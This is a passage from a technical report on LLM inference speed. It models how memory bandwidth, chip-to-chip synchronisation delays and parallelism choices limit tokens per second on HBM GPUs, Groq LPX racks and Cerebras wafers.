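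The table compares the two methods for Llama 3 405B at 8 bits on eight chips, each with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Contexts are 4,096 tokens long, and the speeds ignore the time chips spend communicating with each other.

| | Tensor parallelism | Pipeline parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| One user (tokens/s) | 79 | 10 |
| Eight users, total (tokens/s) | 619 | 79 |
| Exchanges between chips per pass | 378 | 7 |

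The pipeline is slower with eight users because it processes them one after another, and each chip rereads its weights for each user. With many more users per pass, the gap closes because the KV caches then make up most of the traffic.

Erdil points out that a pipeline divides the users into smaller batches, just as separate copies of the model would, and that separate copies don't need to communicate. In inference, a pipeline's only advantage over separate copies is therefore that it helps a large model fit into memory. But pipelines communicate much less than tensor parallelism. According to the Network Based Computing Laboratory (2025), the number of all-reduces in tensor parallelism grows with the number of layers and generated tokens, while pipeline traffic depends on the number of links between stages and its messages stay small.

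### Adding the waiting time

Davies and colleagues' performance model, LIMINAL, extends the roofline to many chips by adding a synchronisation delay:

**pass time = max(compute time, memory time) + exposed delay**

**exposed delay = synchronisations per layer × layers × time per synchronisation**

The compute and memory times use the combined peak FLOP/s and bandwidth of all chips. The delay comes on top because the model assumes that chips do nothing useful while they wait. (Each pipeline stage, if there are any, adds another 0.1 µs.)

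LIMINAL assumes three synchronisations per layer, two for attention and one for the feed-forward block. It assumes each takes 0.2 µs in systems with fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 µs in larger ones. Davies and colleagues took these times from fast specialised hardware and left out software overhead.

Their baseline chip has 4 TB/s of HBM3E bandwidth, 96 GB of memory and a peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s at 8 bits. For Llama 3 405B on 128 of these chips, with one user and a 4,096-token context, the calculation is:

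- Reading: 406 GB ÷ (128 × 4 TB/s) ≈ 0.79 ms
- Arithmetic: 0.003 ms, which overlaps with the reading
- Waiting: 126 layers × 3 × 1.5 µs ≈ 0.57 ms

The pass takes 1.36 ms, or 735 tokens per second, while Davies and colleagues report 776. Using binary terabytes reduces the reading time to 0.72 ms and removes the difference.

On eight chips, reading takes 12.7 ms and waiting less than 0.1 ms, and the paper's figure is 86 tokens per second. Using 16 times as many chips thus makes the model nine times as fast. The paper's results for a single user, in tokens per second, are:

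| Model and context | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 4K | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 70B, 128K | 378 | 990 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 405B, 4K | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| Llama 3 405B, 128K | 80 | 271 | 743 |

The smaller model gains less from extra chips. On 128 chips, its weights take only about 0.13 ms to read, but its 80 layers still cause 0.36 ms of waiting.

Batching is very useful in large systems because more users can share the same waiting time. For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips, Davies and colleagues found that lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second increased the system's output per watt nearly 30-fold.

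Larger systems can also deliver more per chip. With 128K contexts and full memory, Llama 3 405B generates 519 tokens per second on eight chips, or 65 per chip, and 16,000 on 128 chips, or 125 per chip. The weights take up half the memory of the smaller system but only 3% of the larger one, which leaves a greater share for users' caches.

*Serving Intelligence*, a later talk by Sankaralingam on LIMINAL, gives similar speeds for Llama 3 405B but much higher speeds for DeepSeek-V3, such as 522 tokens per second on eight chips instead of 52. The new figure is consistent with counting only the weights a token uses, which the talk puts at 61 billion.

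*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) objects that the baseline chip, which Davies and colleagues say they modelled on Blackwell, has only half the bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200. But its memory and peak FLOP/s are also about half those of a B200, so it corresponds to one of the GPU's two dies. Davies and colleagues claim that no HBM3 system can reach 1,000 tokens per second per user on Llama 3 405B with long contexts, but their equations give just over 1,000 for 128 complete Blackwell GPUs.

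### Why gains from bandwidth taper

More bandwidth shortens only the reading time. Davies and colleagues set the synchronisation time on 128 chips to 0.2 µs and raised the bandwidth per chip from 4 to 120 TB/s. Doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth gave large gains, and further increases gave smaller and smaller gains. The table applies their equations to Llama 3 405B with a 4,096-token context, and adds a column for the normal synchronisation time of 1.5 µs.

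| Bandwidth per chip | Tokens/s at 1.5 µs | Tokens/s at 0.2 µs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 TB/s | 735 | 1,151 |
| 8 TB/s | 1,038 | 2,118 |
| 16 TB/s | 1,307 | 3,652 |
| 32 TB/s | 1,501 | 5,723 |
| 120 TB/s | 1,685 | 9,801 |
| Unlimited | 1,764 | 13,228 |

At 1.5 µs, 30 times the bandwidth makes the model only 2.3 times as fast. The waiting time alone limits it to 1,764 tokens per second. (At unlimited bandwidth, arithmetic would lower the last row slightly.)

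In another test, Davies and colleagues varied the synchronisation time on 128 chips from 0.2 to 10 µs and compared the results with eight chips at a constant 0.2 µs. The 128 baseline chips were faster even at 10 µs. The break-even point calculated from the equations is about 34 µs per synchronisation. Faster memory makes the delay between chips more important. With 30 TB/s per chip, the break-even point drops to 4.7 µs, because eight chips then read the weights so quickly that spreading them over more chips saves little time.

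### The fastest system size

LIMINAL uses the same delay for 17 chips as for 128, but Erdil argues that the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. Splitting each weight matrix along both dimensions works best for large systems. With 64 chips, this gives an eight-by-eight grid, and each all-reduce involves only the eight chips in one row or column.

If these chips form a ring, the data has to travel around it nearly twice, once to add up the partial results and once to distribute the total. With *R* chips, that takes 2(*R* − 1) hops from one chip to the next. Erdil assumes 1 µs per hop and four all-reduces per layer, which gives

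**token latency = layers × 4 × 2 × hop time × (√chips − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (chips × bandwidth)**

for short contexts and batches up to b*. More chips make the second term smaller and the first one larger. At some point the added delay outweighs the faster reading, so there is a fastest system size even if cost is no concern. Setting the derivative to zero gives

**fastest number of chips = (weight bytes ÷ (layers × 4 × hop time × bandwidth))^(2/3)**

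For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, reading the 140 GB of weights at a single chip's memory bandwidth would take 41.8 ms. The other factors in the denominator multiply to 80 × 4 × 1 µs = 0.32 ms. The ratio of these two times is 131, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives 26 chips.

| H100s | Waiting (ms) | Reading (ms) | User speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 10.45 | 90 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 5.22 | 156 |
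| 16 | 1.92 | 2.61 | 221 |
| 26 | 2.62 | 1.61 | 236 |
| 64 | 4.48 | 0.65 | 195 |
| 256 | 9.60 | 0.16 | 102 |

Erdil's own figure for the maximum is 234 tokens per second. The peak is fairly flat, and 16 chips already reach 93% of it.

At the chip count that gives the highest speed, the chips spend more time waiting on communication than reading memory, so shorter delays help more than faster memory. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the maximum from 236 to 310 tokens per second, reached with 16 chips. Halving the hop time would raise it to 364, reached with 41 chips. Running the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, as Google's PaLM models do, can have the same effect as halving the hop time, because it can reduce the number of all-reduces from four to two.

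The formula also implies the rule of thumb that token latency grows with the square root of model size, if the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly does in one well-known family of models. Erdil compares this rule with the best latencies Google measured for PaLM on its TPUs, which were 4, 13 and 32 ms for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Starting from 4 ms, the rule predicts 11 and 33 ms for the larger two.

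### How long does a synchronisation take?

The two models give very different predictions for large systems. For an all-reduce on 128 chips, Erdil's simple formula gives about 21 µs, compared with LIMINAL's 1.5 µs. With Erdil's delays, LIMINAL would predict 89 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips instead of 735. The predicted speed would peak at 127 tokens per second, on 34 chips.

The models differ mainly because Erdil starts from NVIDIA's standard communication library, while Davies and colleagues start from the fastest hardware links that engineers have demonstrated. LIMINAL therefore describes what a very well-engineered system could do, and Erdil's model is closer to what an operator gets with standard software.

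Better software can remove part of the delay. A GPU normally launches a separate small program, or kernel, for each step of a layer, and Erdil puts the delay at about 4 µs per launch. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, which compiles the whole decode step into one continuously running kernel. TileRT reached up to 500 tokens per second per user with a 744-billion-weight model on a single B200 server. Erdil's maximum for DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar size, is 215 on H100s with speculative decoding. The comparison is rough because the hardware and models differ, but it suggests that standard software delays are well above the minimum.

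Both models also assume that chips can't read weights while they wait. Erdil notes that the chips could use that time to load some of the next weights into cache. A layer of a 70-billion-weight model takes 1.75 GB at 16 bits, which would fit into the combined 50 MB caches of 35 H100s. In LIMINAL's example with 128 chips, each chip's share of a layer is about 25 MB. If loading it overlapped completely with the waiting, the pass would take 0.79 ms instead of 1.36 ms, and the speed would rise to about 1,260 tokens per second.

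### Erdil's full model and real providers

Erdil also builds a more detailed model. It includes attention, mixture-of-experts models and network bandwidth, and it assumes that chips sustain 70% of their peak FLOP/s and 75% of their memory bandwidth. It takes the delay of an all-reduce from the code of NVIDIA's communication library:

**6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (√GPUs per server − 1) + 10 µs × log₂ √servers**

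With eight GPUs per server, this is 9 µs for one server and 24 µs for eight. Launching a kernel adds another 4 µs. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, the full model predicts a maximum of 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s.

Newer GPUs raise this maximum slowly. In the same calculation, NVIDIA's V100, which is two generations older than the H100, reaches 105 tokens per second. The number of GPUs needed to reach the maximum changes more, falling from 102 V100s to 24 H100s.

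The fastest system size is rarely the best one to operate. With speculative decoding, the model predicts a maximum of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits, which takes 48 H100s. An eight-GPU system serving a batch of 58 users gives each user half that speed, at a cost of $1.31 per million tokens.

Erdil compared the predictions with the speeds and prices that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, listed for commercial providers in 2024. The fastest provider on NVIDIA hardware served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150, which are 41% and 64% of the simple model's maximums of 966 and 234. The 8B model may fall further short because the simple formula omits the fixed time needed to start an all-reduce, which takes up a larger share of a short pass. The square-root rule was more accurate. Scaling from the 8B model's 400 tokens per second,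 it predicts 135 for a 70B model and 56 for a 405B model, which Erdil found consistent with the leading providers.

Even assuming 8-bit weights, the full model at first predicted a worse combination of speed and price for Llama 3 70B than the leading provider offered. Erdil concludes that the provider must have used speculative decoding or something similar, which roughly halves the latency in the model. He adds in a footnote that faster communication software could be another reason for the gap.

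Erdil added speculative decoding after seeing the mismatch, so the later agreement is weaker evidence for the model. Erdil also chose the model's assumption about how much customers value speed so that the predicted operating points would fit the providers' data. The comparison shows that the predictions have the right order of magnitude, but it can't separate the effects of network delay from those of speculative decoding.

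### Small messages and large ones

So far, the prediction has used a synchronisation time that does not depend on how much data the chips exchange. This is a good approximation when there are only a few users. In a model whose layers pass on 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, one user's message is 20 kB. Erdil estimates that a server with eight H100s takes about 16 µs to exchange the data of 100 users, at the 112 GB/s that NVIDIA's low-latency protocol achieves. One user's data would therefore take 0.16 µs, compared with a fixed delay of 9 µs. The transfer time equals the fixed delay at just under 60 users.

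Ma and Patterson make this argument for interconnects in general. Inference used to fit on one chip, while training needed many, so designers optimised the links for the large messages of training. Decode has small batches and sends small messages very often, which makes latency more important than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson suggest several changes:

- Network layouts with fewer hops between chips, even at some cost in bandwidth
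- Switches that add up partial results as the data passes through them
- Chips that store small incoming messages directly in SRAM, with the arithmetic units close to the network interface
- Using an earlier result when a message is late, if the quality of the answers doesn't suffer

More memory per chip would also help, because a model could then run on fewer chips.

For large batches, bandwidth matters again because each additional user adds network traffic. In Erdil's simple model, which ignores this traffic, the fastest system costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. When the model includes network bandwidth, operators have to reduce the batch to gain speed, and the cost per token rises much further.

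LIMINAL has no term for network bandwidth, so its throughput predictions for very large batches are too high. With 4,096-token contexts, it predicts a total throughput of 337,000 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips. That requires a batch of about 12,000 users, which makes the pass compute-bound, and it takes 35 ms. At 33 kB per user, each synchronisation would combine about 390 MB. By Erdil's traffic formula, each chip would have to receive 63 MB of this, which takes 70 µs at 900 GB/s, but LIMINAL assumes 1.5 µs per synchronisation. Over 378 synchronisations, the transfers add about 27 ms to the pass and lower the throughput to just under 200,000 tokens per second.

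### Sending tokens to experts

Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. In each layer, the system sends every token to the chips that hold its experts and then collects the results. These two exchanges replace the all-reduce in that part of the layer.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by the model's developers, calculate how fast the network would allow DeepSeek-V3 to run. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to eight selected experts and one that all tokens share. Its 7,000 or so numbers take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, with 50 GB/s per GPU, the two exchanges take

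**(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 µs**

The system splits the users into two groups, so that one group can compute while the other uses the network. Each group's exchanges take 121 µs per layer, so a layer takes at least 2 × 121 µs. Over 61 layers, that is at least 14.8 ms per token, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. With the 900 GB/s links of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, the exchanges take 6.7 µs and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

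Zhao and colleagues stress that the second figure is purely theoretical. Their calculation includes bandwidth but not latency. Adding LIMINAL's fixed delay of 1.5 µs to each exchange would leave the InfiniBand limit almost unchanged, at 66 tokens per second, but would lower the rack's limit to about 840.

Memory bandwidth lowers the limit on tokens per second further. The rack has 72 GPUs for 256 experts per layer, so each GPU must hold three or four experts instead of one. At 44 MB per expert, reading them takes about 20 µs at 8 TB/s, three times as long as the exchanges. These reads are repeated for each of the two groups of users in each of the 58 layers with experts. Each token therefore takes at least 2.3 ms, not counting attention, which limits the speed to at most about 440 tokens per second.

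Benchmarks confirm that the faster links help, though by less than the ratio of the bandwidths. When B200 servers spread the experts over more than eight GPUs, each GPU's link bandwidth drops 18-fold, from 900 to 50 GB/s. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* found that the NVL72 rack, which keeps this traffic on its fast links, delivered up to 4.4 times as much throughput per GPU as the B200 servers at 125 tokens per second per user.

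## Predicting performance for chips that use only on-chip memory

Some AI chips have no HBM and keep the whole model in SRAM. The weights stay in place while the system serves the model, and only intermediate results move between chips. Most of these chips hold less than a gigabyte, so even a medium-sized model needs dozens of them. Reading the weights can take so little time that a prediction depends mainly on how many chips the model needs and how long they wait for each other.

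### Groq, Graphcore and Cerebras

Groq, founded in 2016 by a former Google TPU engineer, described its design in the 2020 paper *Think Fast*, according to Tom's Hardware. The LP30, which NVIDIA now sells in a 256-chip rack called Groq 3 LPX, is based on the same design.

On a Groq chip, the compiler does much of the work that control hardware does on other processors. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) describes separate units for matrix arithmetic, vector arithmetic, memory and rearranging data, which all work on vectors of 320 numbers. A vector moves across the chip by one position per clock cycle, so a unit ten positions away receives it exactly ten cycles later. The chip has no caches or queues that could cause variable delays. The compiler can therefore work out, before the program starts, what every unit will do in every cycle.

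The links between chips follow the same schedule. NVIDIA says that an LP30 sends data in the planned cycle and the receiving chip uses the data in the cycle when they arrive, without the requests, waits for confirmation and competition for the link that many systems have. The LP30 also sends results in 320-byte pieces instead of waiting for a whole matrix multiplication to finish.

This brings the chip close to the roofline's assumptions, because cache misses can't change the number of bytes moved and every latency is known at compile time. But a fixed schedule is less suited to work that varies, such as running a mixture-of-experts model, where the choice of experts depends on the token. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) mentions static scheduling of such dynamic workloads as a problem NVIDIA had to handle.

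Graphcore's GC200, an earlier SRAM-based design, has 1,472 small processors called tiles, each with about 600 kB of its own memory. The tiles alternate between computing on their own data and exchanging data with other tiles. Sharma gives the chip's total memory as 900 MB and mentions systems with 64 chips. Such a system has 58 GB of SRAM, too little to hold Llama 3 70B even at 8 bits per weight.

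Cerebras builds much larger chips. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into separate dies, but Cerebras leaves 84 dies joined and runs wires across the gaps where the cuts would be. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that the WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are in use. The spare cores let Cerebras route around manufacturing defects. Each active core has about 49 kB of SRAM, and data can travel between any two active cores without leaving the wafer.

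### Ridge points below ten

The LPX rack performs 315 PFLOP/s at 8 bits and has 40 PB/s of SRAM bandwidth, so its ridge point is about 8 FLOP per byte, the same as a single LP30's. At 8 bits, decode performs 2 FLOP per weight byte for each user, so four users are enough to reach the ridge point. The table compares five chips, and its last column gives the number of users at which multiplying by the weights becomes compute-bound, for weights in the listed format.

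| Chip | SRAM | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Dense peak (TFLOP/s) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) | Users at ridge point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Groq chip | 230 MB | 80 | 188 (16-bit) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Graphcore GC200 | 900 MB | 45 | 250 (16-bit) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Groq LP30 | 500 MB | 156 | 1,230 (8-bit) | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 | 15,600 (16-bit) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB | 43,200 | 31,250 (16-bit) | 0.72 | 0.72 |

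The figures for the first Groq chip and the GC200 come from Sharma. NVIDIA lists a single LP30's bandwidth as 150 TB/s, which would give the rack 38.4 PB/s, so the 40 PB/s figure is evidently rounded up. Cerebras announced the Turbo version in August 2026 with 43.2 PB/s and 250 PFLOP/s, according to a press release carried by AI Infra Summit (2026).

Cerebras's advertised peaks assume that the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because of zeros in the data. Xie and colleagues therefore divide the WSE-3's 125 PFLOP/s by eight, which gives about 15.6 PFLOP/s, and the Turbo's peak in the table is also divided by eight. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* supports this correction, since it gives the previous wafer, the WSE-2, a 16-bit peak of 7.5 PFLOP/s, about half the corrected WSE-3 figure.

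At 16 bits, decoding for a single user has an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. This is above the WSE-3's ridge point of 0.74 FLOP per byte, so the chip is compute-bound with one user, while the H100 reaches its ridge point at 295 users. More bandwidth alone would not raise the WSE-3's roofline limit for this work, but the Turbo's higher clock rate doubles both bandwidth and peak FLOP/s.

With an 8-bit KV cache, attention in Llama 3 70B performs 16 FLOP per byte of cache read, so it too is memory-bound on every HBM chip covered so far but compute-bound on an LP30.

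A chip with a low ridge point can still be slower than one with a higher ridge point. In prefill, an LP30 reaches at most 1.23 PFLOP/s per chip, compared with 17.5 for a Rubin GPU, and its bandwidth helps little.

### Gemma 4 31B on an LPX rack

Google's Gemma 4 31B uses all of its 31 billion weights for every token. At 8 bits each, they take up 31 GB, which fills 62 LP30s. The KV cache needs additional chips, and a full rack has 97 GB left over for it.

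If all 256 chips hold an equal share of the weights and read at the same time, one pass through the model takes

**31 GB ÷ 40 PB/s ≈ 0.78 µs, or 1.3 million tokens per second**

If the chips form a pure pipeline, only one of them reads at a time:

**31 GB ÷ 156 TB/s ≈ 198 µs, or about 5,000 tokens per second**

The arithmetic takes 0.2 µs when all chips work together and 50 µs in the pipeline, so reading is the slower part in both cases.

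Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second, or 291 µs per token, with a context of 100,000 tokens. The roofline for the whole rack is almost 400 times too high for a single user. It leaves out the time the chips are waiting for each other.

Tom's Hardware puts the rack's chip-to-chip latency at 350 ns. The total waiting time also depends on the number of layers, assumed here to be 60, close to the 62 in the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B. With Davies and colleagues' figure of three synchronisations per layer, a pass has 180.

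The number of hops in each synchronisation depends on how many chips share a layer. In a group of eight directly linked chips, each chip can send its partial result to the other seven and add up the results in one hop. Larger groups have to route data through intermediate chips. According to StorageReview, data in Groq's earlier 264-chip network needed up to three hops, so collecting partial results and returning the total could take six.

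| Mapping (8-bit weights) | Reading (µs) | Waiting (µs) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of 62 chips | 198 | 22 | 4,540 |
| Pipeline of 256 chips | 198 | 90 | 3,470 |
| 32 stages of 8 chips, one hop per synchronisation | 25 | 74 | 10,100 |
| 32 stages of 8 chips, two hops | 25 | 137 | 6,170 |
| All 256 chips on every layer, two hops | 0.8 | 126 | 7,890 |
| All 256 chips on every layer, six hops | 0.8 | 378 | 2,640 |

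These estimates leave out the KV cache and assume that waiting never overlaps with other work. Sending results in small pieces allows some overlap, but it can't help much when all 256 chips share each layer, because each layer then has only 13 ns of reading to overlap with hundreds of nanoseconds of waiting.

The predicted speed for a pipeline of 256 chips is within about 1% of the measured speed. This is probably a coincidence, because NVIDIA attributes the result partly to "high tensor parallelism". The measured speed alone isn't enough to tell which mapping was used, because splitting every layer across the whole rack would also give 3,431 tokens per second if each synchronisation took 1.6 µs. That is close to the 1.5 µs that Davies and colleagues assume for large systems.

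### What NVIDIA has not disclosed

NVIDIA's account of the test omits the number of chips, the mapping, the number format and whether the system used speculative decoding. NVIDIA's other published results narrow the possibilities.

A longer context did not slow the rack down. It generated 3,382 tokens per second with 10,000 tokens of context, slightly fewer than with 100,000. In a pure pipeline, reading each gigabyte of KV cache would add 6.4 µs, or about 2% of the time per token. Either Gemma 4's cache is small at 100,000 tokens, or many chips read parts of it at the same time, which fits tensor parallelism.

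NVIDIA states that its configuration caused no loss of precision or model quality. If this means the weights were stored at 16 bits, they took up 62 GB and required at least 124 chips. A pure pipeline would then be limited to about 2,500 tokens per second, so the measured speed would require tensor parallelism or speculative decoding.

Speculative decoding would also explain why the speed varied with the task. On coding questions from SPEED-Bench, a speculative decoding benchmark, NVIDIA measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second, and more than 5,500 on the fastest fifth. Without speculative decoding, a model that uses every weight for every token should take nearly the same time per token on any question, especially on hardware with a fixed schedule. Code is often easier to predict than other text, so the large model would accept more drafted tokens per pass.

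If the large model produced an average of 2.5 tokens per pass in the Artificial Analysis test, each pass and its drafting took about 730 µs. This is longer than any estimate in the table, so the hardware would be further from its limits than the reported speed suggests.

The roofline also gives a reason to use speculative decoding on these chips. In a pure pipeline, the arithmetic for checking four positions takes about as long as reading the weights, and checking more positions slows the pass down. But if all 256 chips share each layer, one more position adds only about 0.2 µs of arithmetic to a pass that takes over 100 µs. The waiting time is then spread over the drafted tokens, as the weight reads are.

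NVIDIA also showed a speed of 10,996 tokens per second (91 µs per token) on stage, more than twice the limit of an 8-bit pipeline. Groups of eight chips with very fast synchronisation could almost reach this speed without speculative decoding, and many slower mappings could reach it with speculative decoding. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's speaker called the figure "self-reported".

The Artificial Analysis result is the median of 50 requests, sent one at a time to a private endpoint. Public services share their hardware among users, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. The company also counts tokens with the same tokenizer for every model, so its count can differ from the number of tokens Gemma generated.

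### Cerebras systems

Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) lists Cerebras as the next-fastest provider in the same test, at 882 tokens per second, or 1,134 µs per token. At 8 bits, Gemma 4's weights fit on one WSE-3 and leave 13 GB for caches. For each token, reading the weights takes 1.5 µs and the arithmetic takes 4 µs, so the roofline allows about 250,000 tokens per second.

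Here too, the missing time is mostly delay, because partial results must cross the wafer before the next step can start. Davies and colleagues assume 800 ns for each synchronisation on a hypothetical wafer-scale chip with 25 dies. At the same 180 synchronisations, that adds 144 µs and lowers the prediction to about 6,800 tokens per second. The public endpoint reached 13% of this. Sharing the hardware with other users could explain part of the gap, but Cerebras's number format, software delays and number of wafers are also unknown.

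Other models run faster than Gemma 4 31B on Cerebras hardware. HyperAccel's *Know Your Enemy, Know Yourself Part 5* reports about 3,000 tokens per second for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. gpt-oss-120B has nearly four times as many weights as Gemma 4 31B but uses only about 5 billion of them per token. It also has 36 layers, so it needs fewer synchronisations.

Large models need many wafers. Cerebras divided Llama 3 70B, which takes up 140 GB, among four WSE-3s. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, needs about 20 wafers for a context of a million tokens and about 40 for 256 simultaneous requests. These estimates are consistent with 4-bit weights, which would take up 800 GB and fill 18 wafers. The extra 20 wafers for 256 requests would provide about 3.4 GB of cache per request.

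The wafers work as a pipeline because the connections between them are slow. A WSE-3 can send 150 GB/s off the wafer, a sixth of the NVLink bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU. Every die on the wafer has to have the same pattern, so adding more link circuits at the edge would mean repeating them on all 84 dies, most of which are not at the edge.

This bandwidth is enough for a pipeline, since one token's 20 kB of intermediate results take only 0.13 µs to send. The fixed delay between wafers is much longer, about 5 µs in the CS-3, the system built around the WSE-3. With 20 wafers, each token spends 100 µs in transit. Splitting each layer of a 60-layer model across wafers would require 180 synchronisations of at least 5 µs each, limiting the speed to about 1,100 tokens per second.

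The newer CS-4 system, with the Turbo wafer, reduces the delay between wafers to 3 µs through a switch or 2 µs over a direct link. Xie and colleagues estimate that the largest models run at about 2,000 tokens per second per user on the CS-3 and will reach nearly 4,000 on the CS-4. A simple calculation gives a similar ratio. At 2,000 tokens per second, each token takes 500 µs. If 100 µs of that is transit between 20 wafers, doubling the clock rate cuts the remaining 400 µs to 200 µs. Transit over the faster switched links adds 60 µs, for a total of 260 µs per token, or about 3,800 tokens per second.

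Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets the CS-5, due in 2027, a target of up to 10,000 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B. That allows 100 µs per token, or about 0.56 µs for each of 180 synchronisations, even if everything else took no time. Reaching the target requires faster synchronisation than Davies and colleagues assumed, fewer synchronisations, or generating several tokens per pass.

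### Caches compete with weights

Memory capacity determines both how many chips a model needs and how many users those chips can serve at once. An LPX rack holding Llama 3 70B at 8 bits has 58 GB left for 8-bit KV caches. That is enough for 86 users with 4,096 tokens of context each, but only two with 131,072 tokens, because each of the longer caches takes up 21.5 GB, the memory of 43 chips.

With so few users, a rack that splits each layer across all of its chips spends nearly all its time waiting. Large HBM systems spread these delays over more users, but here the SRAM has no room for the extra users' caches. A pipeline has a similar problem, because keeping 20 wafers busy takes at least 20 groups of users, and each group's caches take up SRAM.

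Long contexts are common. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of 96,300 tokens. Cerebras's public endpoints supported at most 128,000 tokens. Each CS-3 comes with a server that can store caches in 6 TB of ordinary DRAM. At 150 GB/s, moving one of the 21.5 GB caches onto the wafer takes 143 milliseconds, which is acceptable between requests but far too slow to repeat for every token.

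Latent attention makes caches smaller but is slower on these chips. For the model in Meng and Pan's *GQLA*, storing expanded keys and values at 8 bits takes 4.4 times as much memory as storing the latent vectors. Both methods are compute-bound on an LP30, where the expanded method is 3.4 times as fast because it needs less arithmetic. A designer therefore has to choose between serving more users and processing each user's cache faster.

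Mixture-of-experts models use SRAM inefficiently, because most of the stored experts are idle for any given token. StorageReview estimates that DeepSeek-R1's feed-forward weights take up 623 GB and need roughly five LPX racks. The 623 figure is evidently in gibibytes, since the 669 billion one-byte weights that StorageReview counts take up 669 GB. At 128 GB per rack, the weights need six racks, before adding attention weights or caches. One way to limit the SRAM needed is to leave attention and the caches to GPUs, so that growing contexts don't require more of it.

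An LPX rack also has 12 TB of DDR5 memory, according to NVIDIA. This memory can store models and data that aren't in use, but its capacity should not be added to the SRAM capacity when predicting performance. If the chips had to read some of the weights from DDR5 for every token, its much lower bandwidth would limit their speed.

### SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

Chipmakers used to fit more SRAM on the same area with each new manufacturing process. The three generations of Cerebras wafers show how this has slowed down:

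| Wafer | Process | SRAM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 16 nm | 18 GB | – |
| WSE-2 | 7 nm | 40 GB | 2.2× |
| WSE-3 | 5 nm | 44 GB | 1.1× |

Xie and colleagues report that the number of logic transistors grew by about 50% from the WSE-2 to the WSE-3. They also report that SRAM cells in the most common 3 nm process are no smaller than at 5 nm, and they expect no improvement at 2 nm or beyond. SRAM already takes up half the wafer's area, so adding more would leave less room for arithmetic. The CS-4 still uses the 5 nm wafer and has the same 44 GB of SRAM, even though its bandwidth and peak FLOP/s have doubled.

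Forecasts for these chips should therefore treat bandwidth and capacity separately. A higher clock rate can still increase bandwidth, but a model twice as large needs about twice as many chips, which usually adds delay. Smaller number formats help with both because they reduce the number of chips needed and the bytes each chip reads.

The alternative is to stack memory on top of the processor. NVIDIA plans to add layers of SRAM to a later Groq chip, the LP40. Cerebras plans to use stacked DRAM in the CS-6. The system would then no longer be SRAM-only and would need a separate roofline for the DRAM.

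### Training models that do not fit

A Cerebras wafer can train models much larger than its SRAM through a method called weight streaming. The intermediate results stay on the wafer and the weights move, the reverse of the arrangement used for inference.

1. An external memory system sends the weights of the first layer to the wafer.
2. The wafer applies them to all tokens in the batch as they arrive, then discards them and receives the next layer.
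3. In the backward pass, the weights arrive again in reverse order. The wafer sends back gradients, which say how each weight should change.
4. The external system updates the weights.

Several wafers can train the same model on different text. A network sends every wafer the same weights and adds up the gradients on the way back.

The roofline for streaming uses the bandwidth of the external link instead of the SRAM:

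**15.6 PFLOP/s ÷ 150 GB/s ≈ 104,000 FLOP per byte**

This ridge point is hundreds of times higher than the H100's. In the forward pass at 16 bits, the intensity equals the number of tokens in the batch, so a batch of 104,000 tokens is enough to keep the wafer compute-bound. Training batches for large models often contain millions of tokens, although the wafer may have to process them in smaller parts.

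The 44 GB of SRAM limits how many tokens' intermediate results fit on the wafer. For a model like Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, storing just the input to every layer takes 1.3 MB per token, so the wafer has room for about 33,500 tokens. Sending the weights over the link twice takes 1.9 seconds, while the forward and backward arithmetic for that many tokens takes 0.9 seconds at peak speed. Without other ways to save memory, the link would limit training to about half the wafer's peak speed.

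Streaming weights is too slow for ordinary decode because each weight is used for too few tokens per transfer. Sending Llama 3 70B's 140 GB of weights over the link takes 0.93 seconds, so a single user would get about one token per second.

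## Choosing between on-chip memory, HBM, stacked DRAM and mixed systems

A buyer usually starts with a model, a context length, a required user speed and a limit on power or cost. The model and context determine how many bytes the system has to store and read, and the speed determines how long each pass can take. The chips spend part of that time waiting for each other, so the memory has to deliver the data in the remainder:

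**bandwidth needed = bytes read per pass ÷ (1 ÷ user speed − waiting time)**

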